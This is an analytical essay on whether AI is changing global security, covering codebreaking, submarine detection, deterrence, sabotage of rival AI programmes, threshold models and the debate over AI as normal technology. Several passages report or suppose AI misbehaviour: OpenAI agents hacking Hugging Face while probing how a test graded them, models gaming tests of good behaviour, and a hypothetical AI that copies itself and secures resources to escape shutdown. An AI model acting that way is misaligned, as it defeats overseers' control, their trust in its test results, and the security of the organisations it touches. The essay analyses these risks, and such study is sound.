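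Otto reports that separate work by Anthropic also weakened the mathematics behind two of the new replacement standards. The work poses no practical danger, but the company is "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. The cryptographer Matthew Green is more hopeful. In July he argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is choosing new codes anyway and can test them hard before it depends on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems that codes rely on.

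New encryption cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. If a government changes its encryption in 2027, that does not protect a cable intercepted in 2020. This loss cannot be reversed, although most secrets become less valuable with time.

### Weapons that somebody has to build

An attack on a code can be carried out entirely on a computer. Generous and colleagues are less convincing when they put two military problems in the same class: designing shaped charges, which focus an explosion into a narrow jet, and finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles. A computer can easily simulate a design, but simulations are sometimes wrong, and a search through a million designs will turn up many that succeed only because of errors in the simulation.

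Suppose that one design in a million works and that the simulation wrongly approves one in a thousand of the rest. A search of a million designs would then produce about a thousand false successes and one real one, and only physical tests could tell them apart. Testing them all would cost about $10 million at $10,000 a test, which many governments would pay for an important weapon, but about $10 billion if each test were a $10 million trial at sea.

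A country that worked out in 2035 how to detect submarines would still have to build the sensors, spread them across an ocean and keep them running, and its rivals might notice. The time it takes to build and deploy hardware therefore slows attackers as well as defenders. The mismatch that Generous and colleagues fear is more plausible for weapons made of information than for those that need factories and fleets.

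One reason Pruet and colleagues give to expect faster science is that experiments are increasingly automated, which would lower the cost of physical tests. They also quote Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who suspect that AI could slow science down. Researchers may keep a wrong theory for longer if AI makes good predictions from it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the technology's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it.

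As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They don't find this reassuring, because a country with such a breakthrough would hide it. That is fair, but the lack of known breakthroughs isn't evidence for their view either. They guess that adversaries are, or soon will be, generating and evaluating tens of thousands of breakthroughs in critical military technologies each week. They give no source for this guess and use it to support a request for a large computing centre at laboratories like their own.

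### Finding the submarines

Generous and colleagues distinguish four ways in which deterrence could fail. The most familiar is that a breakthrough prevents the victim from retaliating. Nuclear deterrence requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Governments protect this capability by putting missiles in hardened silos or by hiding them on submarines or on vehicles that keep moving.

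The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities, was becoming easier because accurate missiles could destroy weapons in concrete shelters and better sensors could find hidden ones. They wrote before today's AI models existed, so if they are right, nuclear weapons were already becoming more vulnerable without AI, which could only speed up the process.

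The argument that technology is outrunning deterrence is hardest to make for submarines. According to Pruet and colleagues, three NATO countries and Russia treat the difficulty of finding missile submarines as a central part of deterrence. Researchers have long tried to use AI to detect the faint magnetic disturbance of a steel hull and combine it with other signals. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors but need intense cold. One that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. AI shows some promise in the search for such materials, but as of February 2026 Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

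A submarine's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a detector ten times as sensitive can detect it only about twice as far away. If each sensor could detect a submarine within one kilometre, covering a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take about 320,000 sensors. Making every sensor ten times as sensitive would reduce the number to about 70,000. A transparent ocean would therefore require very cheap sensors or some other way of detecting submarines, as well as better detectors.

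An attacker also has to find every submarine at about the same time. If four are on patrol and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all four is about 66%. That leaves about a one in three chance of devastating retaliation, which few leaders would accept. This calculation assumes that each hunt succeeds or fails independently. A breakthrough that worked against one submarine might work against the whole class, which makes the scenario in the OpenAI paper dangerous even if it is unlikely. A country that normally has a single missile submarine on patrol, as Britain does, is more vulnerable because an attacker would have only one to find.

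AI could also help countries hide their forces. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include a transparent ocean among possible "superweapons", also describe a "fog of war machine" that would generate elaborate deceptions to mask a country's intentions or capabilities. Generous and colleagues would prefer a wider variety of weapons. The United States has developed many weapons that it chose not to deploy and that do not share the weaknesses of its present forces, and it could keep some of these ready. They admit that this might start an arms race. On present evidence, the counterforce argument is much stronger for silos and mobile launchers than for submarines in the open ocean.

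### Unknown attackers and faster crises

A country cannot retaliate against an attacker it cannot identify, even if its forces survive the attack. Generous and colleagues mention germs with a long latency and sophisticated cyber attacks as examples of this problem. Weak encryption would make it worse, and Pruet and colleagues warn that compromised communications raise the risk of forged messages and of escalation by mistake.

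Deterrence does not need certain detection if the punishment is severe. An attacker that would lose a hundred times as much from being caught as it would gain from the attack should hold back even if the chance of discovery is only 2%. But the victim has to be willing to act. A government that must be 90% sure before launching missiles will launch them at 95% but not at 85%, so a small loss of confidence could remove the whole threat. On the test of what restrains actors, that would be an abrupt change in kind. It would be less abrupt if governments answered weaker evidence with milder penalties. They can also retaliate years later, when a defector or an intercepted message provides the missing evidence, and an attacker cannot rule this out.

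Another kind of failure is a crisis that escalates faster than leaders can manage it. Leaders have traditionally thought of escalation as a ladder, with time on each rung to stop and negotiate. Generous and colleagues fear that AI could turn harassment below the level of open war into a major conflict, skipping the rungs between. It is also unclear where each side's limits lie. Generous and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the United States would strike first if China were about to use a new AI-designed weapon against Taiwan. Fighting mainly with machines might also make war seem more acceptable, because fewer soldiers would die.

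Pruet and colleagues explain how small improvements in planning software could cause sudden jumps in what a commander can do. For example, a supply route might look attractive for six moves and become a disaster on the seventh. Software that looks five or six moves ahead would fall into this trap. Software that looks seven moves ahead would avoid it, and its owner could set similar traps for others.

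Faster analysis does not force anyone to act faster. If a machine can sort radar data in one minute instead of twenty, a president with half an hour to decide gains nineteen minutes to think. The pressure to act quickly comes mostly from fear of losing one's weapons in an attack. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait until it understands what has happened. If it loses that trust, a false alarm becomes much more dangerous, so fear of detection could do harm even if submarines never became easy to find.

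### An adversary that nobody controls

Deterrence might also fail against an AI system outside human control. Generous and colleagues suggest that if such a system could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power and energy, then sanctions, legal penalties and even military force might lose their effect. Until it could do these things, it would depend on machines that somebody could switch off, so containment would matter more than deterrence. They recommend studying such systems on computers with no outside connection and preparing response teams in advance. They also object that developers train AI on the methods for detecting malicious behaviour, which they compare to giving an enemy one's war plans.

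AI systems have already caused security incidents without being told to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. An AI system that can break into a company is still far from one that can survive on its own while people try to shut it down.

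The most direct outside assessment comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, known as misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

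The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

Reassurance that depends on limited capabilities weakens as those capabilities grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

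Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, a low risk estimate made in July would be a poor guide to risk the following year. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on tests of good behaviour because they learned in training to game them. The evidence therefore supports a low estimate for the models of mid-2026 but does not justify much confidence about their successors.

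### Striking a rival's AI programme first

If a country's AI project might give it a decisive advantage, or escape its control, its rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on this, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the stalemate in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect others to sabotage its project, and so holds back.

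They describe how a rival might escalate. It might begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt the training of a model, much as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building or threaten unrelated targets. They think hiding the computers underground would help little, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it along the way. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

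How strongly a nation is tempted to strike first depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one of which is permanently behind. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker nation loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if a small lead can suddenly become a decisive advantage, waiting may look worse. For example, a strike might cause the weaker nation 20 units of harm, while its rival's complete success would cause it 100. If the weaker nation puts the chance of that success at 10%, its expected loss from waiting is 10, so it should wait. A revised intelligence estimate that raised the chance to 30% would raise the expected loss to 30, and could therefore lead it to strike.

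Pruet and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas and ordinary elsewhere. The December cryptography findings look like an example. They gave two companies an ability that would interest any intelligence service, but gave no one general dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the existing situation and as potentially stable. Barnett and Scher (2025) are less sure of its stability in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They rate the risk of war under mutual threats of sabotage as high, and would rather build the means for an internationally agreed halt to dangerous AI development. They argue that MAIM is stable only if states can see one another's projects clearly and disrupt them when necessary. AI companies would therefore need security good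 enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign intelligence services.

Training the most advanced models currently takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, though Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. But seeing a building does not reveal what the models inside it can do. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in encryption with unreleased models, and they are keeping the exact timing of the discoveries secret. A foreign government could not have learned of the discoveries by counting the companies' chips.

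The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also weak because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which nobody could miss. A state that relies on MAIM has to act before the danger is clear, on its own judgement of where a research project is heading, and that judgement may be wrong. If it bombs a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, it also risks the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing these dangers by placing data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on what each kind of sabotage means, and using inspections to separate threatening projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest that AI systems could carry out the inspections and report only whether a project complies, so that no foreign inspector sees the code.

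Pruet and colleagues point out that a nation is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's progress. The leading country therefore has a reason to let others see how far it has got, but also a reason to keep quiet about its most valuable discoveries, which its rivals would most want to know about.

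## How gradual changes could add up to a sudden one

A bomb that anyone could make, or a sensor that exposed every submarine, would be a single decisive invention. Threshold models describe how small changes could add up to a similar effect.

Water heated from 20°C to 90°C stays liquid. At sea level it boils at 100°C, and the steam takes up about 1,600 times as much space as the liquid. Physicists call temperature the control variable because changing it moves the water from one state to the other, and the boiling point is the threshold.

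Some transitions are hard to undo because the new state helps to sustain itself. Suppose that a hundred identical countries are deciding whether to have a new weapon. Each scores the general level of danger, adds half the share of other countries that have the weapon, and arms itself if the total is above 1. While nobody is armed, the danger has to rise above 1 before anyone acts, and then they all do. Once they are all armed, they stay armed until the danger falls to 0.5. If it falls only to 0.9, they all keep the weapon, even though they were unarmed at 0.9 before. Physicists call this hysteresis, and it matters for the last of the five tests, whether the old state can be restored.

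### A network that joins up

Networks can also have thresholds. Suppose that a million organisations have random links to one another, c each on average. The share S that belongs to one large connected cluster satisfies:

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

An organisation is outside the cluster only if none of its links leads to a member of the cluster. On average it has cS such links, and in a large random network the chance of having none is exp(−cS). The share of organisations in the cluster is therefore 1 − exp(−cS).

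If c is 0.9, the only solution is zero. The network has 450,000 links, but its largest cluster contains well under 1% of the organisations. Adding 100,000 links raises c to 1.1 and puts about 18% of the organisations, or 176,000, in one cluster. At c = 2 the share is about 80%. The threshold is at 1 because a search from a random starting point finds, on average, c new organisations at each step, so it soon runs out if c is below 1 but may keep growing if c is above 1.

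This differs from boiling because the cluster starts small, containing only about 2% of the network at c = 1.01. It also differs from the arms example because removing the extra links breaks the cluster up again. A system can therefore have a threshold without a sudden jump or lasting damage, and people who speak of a phase change in security should say which of the three they expect.

### Failures that spread between infrastructures

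Phone masts need electricity, power companies need phones and computers to run the grid, and hospitals need both. How far a failure spreads depends on how many further failures each one causes on average, which is the average number of dependants multiplied by the chance that each one fails too. With ten dependants and a 9% chance, the result is 0.9, and failures tend to die out. If backup batteries get slightly worse and the chance rises to 11%, the result is 1.1, and a local fault can spread across the country. Even then, about 82% of random faults would stay small, so a few years without a large outage would not prove that the network was safe.

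Real infrastructure isn't random, and some links protect people. If a hospital has two power suppliers that each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, it loses both only 1% of the time. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2018) summarises earlier research that further complicates the simple model. In one study of power grids, the damage from an attack had little to do with how many connections the target had, but in a model of banks, more connections made contagion more likely and faster.

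Another study they cite found that blackouts in several countries follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. Its model suggests that power systems gradually drift towards a critical point. If so, grids have long operated near that point, and an enormous blackout, though alarming, would not be evidence that the nature of the threat had changed.

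### When more players join the game

The control variable might be the number of links in a network or the number of people who have a dangerous technology. In *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?*, Kusnezov and Jones (2017) examine "democratized technologies" such as cyber tools and gene editing, which are becoming cheap enough for many people to use. They ask whether controlling these technologies is the same problem as controlling nuclear weapons, only larger, or a different kind of problem.

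They base their answer on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In their view, a lasting treaty is such an equilibrium, which negotiators can discover but can't create if the game doesn't have one.

In their model, each player has a list of strategies and a running score for each. Every round, the old scores shrink by a fraction α, the rate at which players forget, and the latest payoffs add to them. Players then choose a strategy with a probability proportional to exp(β × score). If β is close to zero they choose almost at random, and if it is large they nearly always choose whatever has worked best. The payoffs are random numbers, adjusted for how far the players' interests conflict. For large games, Kusnezov and Jones take from earlier work by Sanders, Galla and Farmer the result that strategies settle down only if, roughly:

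α ÷ β > √p

where p is the number of players. Otherwise, behaviour is chaotic, and players keep changing their strategies unpredictably. If α ÷ β were 20, the boundary would be at 400 players. A technology could spread from 100 users to 300 with little effect on stability, and then lose it on the way to 500.

Kusnezov and Jones argue that cyber is well inside the chaotic region because hackers remember what worked and repeat it, and there are many of them. But they did not measure α or β for hackers or anyone else. If α is much smaller than β, as they suppose, the condition fails even for two players (although the formula is not meant for such small games). So by their own estimate, the spread of the technology isn't what makes cyber unstable.

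The suggestion that chaotic games may have no equilibrium also goes too far. John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and strategies has at least one, provided that players can randomise. The model shows that people who learn by trial and error may never reach it. That is a less serious problem for treaties, because part of a negotiator's job is to find agreements that trial and error would miss.

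The remedy is also odd, because to satisfy the condition with many players, regulators would have to push β towards zero, so that everyone chose almost at random. If hackers picked their targets at random, their attacks would be statistically steady, but nobody would be safer. Kusnezov and Jones more usefully suggest looking for small, well-placed interventions, which can sometimes steady a chaotic physical system. Their paper gives a reason to doubt that nuclear treaties are a good model for cyber, but doesn't show that cyber has crossed a threshold.

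### A network of global risks

Niu and colleagues fitted their own model to historical data. It covers the risks in the World Economic Forum's annual risk reports, from fiscal crises to weapons of mass destruction. In any month, each risk is either active or inactive. An inactive risk can start by itself, or an active risk linked to it can trigger it. If a risk has a 2% chance of starting by itself in a given month, and five active linked risks each have a 1% chance of triggering it, the total chance that it starts that month is about 6.8%.

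The links come from a survey in which the Forum asked experts to name three to six pairs of strongly connected risks. The researchers labelled 62 risks as active or inactive in every month from 2000 to 2016, which gave them 12,648 data points, and then estimated the model settings that made this history most likely. They found that economic risks became less active and less influential after 2014, and that technological risks were still the least influential group in 2017, although their influence was growing.

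The researchers tested whether the links mattered by comparing the model with one that had none. The most extreme of 156 months was 1.82 standard deviations from the average in the linked model and 2.67 in the unlinked one. They considered such a month very unlikely without links, since it has a 0.38% chance. But 156 months would produce about 0.6 such months on average, so this is weak evidence that the links matter. An earlier test they describe is more persuasive because the linked model outperformed 60 alternatives, including an unlinked one, at the 95% confidence level.

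Niu and colleagues did not test for a threshold. The earlier work on the 2013 network comes closest to doing so, because it followed cascades that began with a single risk when no other risk could start on its own. The chance that a cascade was still going fell exponentially with time. That decline would be expected below a threshold, but in a network of only 50 risks, cascades can also die out above it.

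The model has other limits. The links are opinions, and the researchers chose what counted as active, such as American unemployment above 7.5% or a terrorist attack with at least 100 deaths. A bad epidemic also gets the same on-off label as one that kills millions. Most importantly, the researchers left several technological dangers out of the later networks, mainly because these had not yet happened, so the model provides little information about them.

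### The convergence thesis

Many analysts think new technologies matter most in combination. In *Emerging Technologies*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Manning (2020) called AI "a synthesizing enabler" that could bring other new technologies together. He thought that over two decades the combination might change war as much as nuclear weapons had.

Improvements in two technologies can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a country's sensors can find half of an enemy's missile launchers and its missiles can destroy half of those found, or 25% of the total. Improving either figure to 90% raises the share destroyed to 45%, a gain of 20 points. Improving both raises it to 81%, a gain of 56 points, so analysts who studied sensors and missiles separately would underestimate the danger. But the share still rises smoothly. A sudden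 change would require something more, such as each failure causing more than one further failure, or each country's weapons giving its neighbours a reason to arm.

Manning's military examples are mostly separate ways a country could lose its ability to retaliate. Underwater drones might find its submarines, hypersonic missiles might evade its defences, lasers might disable its satellites, and cyber attacks might cripple its command systems. Manning does not estimate how much worse these threats would be together.

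For *Negative Multiplicity*, a study from a Hamburg peace research institute, Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) asked 30 experts to score how 12 military technologies might by 2040 affect arms races, the temptation to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, and the humanitarian rules of war. The experts expected every technology to worsen at least one of these, and six to worsen all three. An algorithm then grouped technologies with similar scores. The group that worried experts most contained anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and AI for information warfare, which have almost nothing in common technically.

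This is a good reason not to plan arms control one technology at a time, but it isn't evidence that the technologies interact. The experts, all from Western Europe or North America, scored each technology separately, and two technologies can have similar effects without strengthening each other's. Smoking and asbestos, for example, both harm the lungs, but researchers had to study people exposed to both to learn that they interact. Favaro and colleagues say only that the joint effects "could be simultaneous, interactive, and non-linear" and call for exercises to study them. The experts also thought that AI and quantum technology for surveillance and command could make crises safer by giving leaders better information, so some interactions might reduce risk.

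The most developed version of the thesis is *Converging Risks*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) based on workshops with more than 300 people. It argues that governments built separate institutions for nuclear, chemical and other dangers, but AI now connects these fields and affects threat, vulnerability and consequence at once. For instance, poor oversight of an AI system is a vulnerability that might turn the system itself into a new threat. FAS says on the summary page that AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk" but changes how existing ones interact. Its *FAS FLI AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) goes further, saying that AI technologies "alter the nature of global risks".

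*Converging Risks* draws on two contrasting older theories. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, holds that serious accidents are to be expected wherever parts interact in unforeseen ways and failures spread faster than operators can understand them. High-reliability theory comes from studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control, where discipline and constant learning have kept dangerous work remarkably safe. The Federation doubts that those habits will survive commercial competition and the use of AI systems spread across many organisations. That doubt is plausible, but it is a judgement about institutions rather than a measured result.

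The evidence for particular interactions varies a great deal:

| Interaction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Malware spreads from one organisation to many others | Documented, most clearly by NotPetya in 2017 |
| Automated trading systems set one another off | Documented: the Federation of American Scientists cites rapid market swings |
| A housing crash leads to unemployment and a debt crisis | Documented after 2007, and included in the data of Niu and colleagues |
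| AI misreads a warning and speeds up a nuclear crisis | Argued by analogy: a Soviet warning system raised a false alarm in 1983, without AI |
| Several new weapons together remove a country's ability to retaliate | Asserted: neither Manning nor Favaro and colleagues measured a joint effect |

The documented cases show that risks interact, but also that such interaction is not new. Most of the combinations that would be new lack direct evidence. One change that concerns the Federation could be hard to reverse. Officers who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it and so come to rely on it more, and switching the system off would not restore that skill.

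### What would have to be measured

We can tell how close water is to boiling by measuring its temperature, but the convergence literature names no comparable variable for global security that anyone has measured. A sceptic can therefore fairly say that "phase change" is only a metaphor, and that it adds drama but no information to the claim that things are getting worse quickly. There may still be a threshold, since water boiled before anyone had a thermometer, but without such a measurement nobody can say how close it is.

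To test whether gradual changes add up to a sudden one, researchers would have to name the variable that changes gradually, track it for years, and show that a separate measure of harm responds much more strongly once that variable passes a certain value. A steep curve is not enough, because something that doubles every year produces one without any threshold. A change point in the record of wars is not enough either, because it gives the date of a shift but not its cause. A claim that the change is permanent also requires evidence that reversing the cause does not reverse the effect.

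Cyber attacks would be a good first case. The control variable could be c, the average number of further organisations that each infected organisation infects. In the simple network model, as long as c is below 1, the average outbreak reaches 1 ÷ (1 − c) organisations, including the first. That is two organisations when c is 0.5, five at 0.8, ten at 0.9 and twenty at 0.95. Outbreaks would grow noticeably before the threshold, so someone who kept good records might see it approaching. There would be no such warning if an attacker found a flaw in software that everyone used, because c could then jump from 0.5 to 2 overnight.

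If more people become able to kill on a mass scale, attempts would rise roughly in proportion to their number, without a threshold of this kind. There may, however, be a threshold in how much defenders can handle. A company that can repair 100 software flaws a week keeps up when researchers report 95. At 105, its backlog grows by five a week, although reports have risen by only about a tenth. Companies could measure the ratio of flaws found to flaws repaired, which also matters in models of competition between attackers and defenders. If the ratio fell below 1 again, the backlog would shrink, but this would not undo any attacks that had happened in the meantime.

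## The case for continuity

Defenders of continuity doubt that new tools will push the world past a threshold as quickly as their inventors expect, because a tool changes nothing until people and organisations use it. Some add that officials have long described their own time as uniquely dangerous, or that skill and politics decide wars more than equipment does.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made this case about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool that people can keep under control and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. The term doesn't rule out major effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

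They divide technological change into several stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Application turns the method into a product that does a particular job. Then people and firms have to adopt the product, which may mean changing habits, workplaces and even the law. A breakthrough in methods does little to speed up the later stages, because different things hold them back.

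Applications develop slowly where mistakes are harmful. AlphaZero learned within hours to beat any human at chess by playing against itself, since a lost game harms nobody. Driverless cars also improve through practice and correction, but they have to practise on real roads, and the process took over two decades. A sepsis-detection program that Epic sold to hospitals did well in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly been detecting what doctors already suspected.

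Adoption can be slower still. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little measurable effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and trained workers differently. Adoption of generative AI looks faster, since 40% of American adults were using it in August 2024, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

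If this is right, a sudden advance in the laboratory changes the world only gradually, and defenders keep most of the time they had before. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, which involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. Their argument therefore applies mainly to what criminals, terrorists and AI systems themselves might do, and doesn't address the worry about missile submarines.

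### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and repair many kinds of harm. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user works in marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences at the target, in email filters, safer browsers and staff training. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for materials. They would also give defenders good AI tools, require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

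They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them. Their May 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that nuclear controls were enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best models. A government that wanted real control would have to license models and restrict open ones, and a cheaper way to train them could still make those controls ineffective. They also point out that free programs have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and that defenders have made good use of them. That precedent is imperfect, because an AI agent can also exploit the flaws it finds.

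Resilience works well against harms that a society can survive and learn from. Unless defences are ready beforehand, it works less well against the pathogen Bostrom imagines, which kills billions after a single release.

### Fast attackers and slow institutions

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted that AI would change the economy slowly but was much more worried about its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their May essay, conceding that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They explained that their reassurance about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance and on society's ability to build resilience.

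Slow adoption supports the case for continuity in the economy, but it can considerably weaken that case in security, because the delays that hold back a hospital's use of AI also hold back its defences. Suppose that criminals learn to use a new tool in one month and that half of all hospitals take more than two years to install protection against it. Those hospitals would be exposed for more than 23 months, and the slower they were to install it, the longer they would be exposed.

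Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, reported in March that three prominent security experts thought AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, repeated the point by Britain's NCSC that the weaknesses are familiar, but also wrote that a "fundamental shift is underway". The two statements are consistent if the shift is in speed and cost.

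By September the two Princeton researchers had revised more of their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to events such as the Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents were trying to find out how a test was grading them. The pair admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They now think AI could plausibly upset the balance between attack and defence in cyber security, and they want urgent action.

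Kapoor and Narayanan still think that events support continuity. The agents' behaviour became public while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce. On this account, society gets small warnings before large disasters. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a similar view among security experts, who believe that familiar measures can largely control such systems. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, but they do not think anyone has solved the problem of controlling more capable agents. The evidence is also biased, since an agent that hid its traces well would not appear in the list of incidents.

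Other critics reject the whole framework. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can spread gradually at first and still be unlike anything before it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the pair's claims, beginning with slow diffusion. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence within one year. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that an AI system cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. This argument is persuasive for clinical trials and factory floors, but less so for attacks carried out entirely on computers, which face fewer outside obstacles.

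### The record of AI forecasts

The recent record gives people who expect continuity little reason to hope that AI will improve more slowly than its makers say. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

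| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
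| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
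| Effect on GDP and employment | Small so far (most forecasters) | Small so far |

Forecasters made their worst errors about what AI can do. Forecasts of its effect on the wider economy held up, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention and adoption. They have also said that their view doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. But this gives security planners little comfort, because attackers need only the capabilities, which forecasters misjudged.

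Some forecasts were too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and they later raised the figure to 75%. At 75% of the predicted pace, a change expected to take one year would take about 16 months, which is still little time to rebuild a country's defences.

### Officials and the most dangerous time ever

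In 1993, soon after the Cold War ended, James Woolsey, who was about to take over the CIA, said that America had slain a dragon but now lived in a jungle full of poisonous snakes. In February 2012 General Martin Dempsey, America's most senior military officer, told Congress that this was the most dangerous time in his lifetime, though he had been ten years old during the Cuban missile crisis. Two years later James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that he had not seen the country face more crises and threats in his more than half a century in intelligence.

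Micah Zenko and Michael Cohen attacked this habit in their 2012 *Foreign Affairs* article *Clear and Present Safety*. They began with a speech in which Mitt Romney, then running for president, said it was wishful thinking to believe the world was becoming safer. They replied that great powers were not fighting one another and that America had no rival of equal strength. Terrorists killed more than 13,000 people worldwide in 2010, of whom 15 were American citizens. Yet in a 2009 survey, 69% of members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an elite American think tank, thought the world was at least as dangerous for the United States as it had been during the Cold War.

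Zenko and Cohen blame incentives for the exaggeration of threats. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, contractors and think tanks find it easier to raise money when the world seems dangerous. Republicans gain by accusing Democrats of weakness, and Democrats exaggerate threats to protect themselves from the charge. Officials may lose their careers for missing an attack but are rarely punished for predicting one that never comes. People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so one televised bombing affects their judgment more than years without one.

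In *Overblown* (2006), the political scientist John Mueller argued that the threat of terrorism was exaggerated. He calculated that international terrorism had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s as lightning had, or as allergic reactions to peanuts had. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), he and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the extra $75 billion or so America was spending each year on homeland security would be worth the cost only if it stopped more than four attacks a day on the scale of the car bombing attempted in Times Square in 2010.

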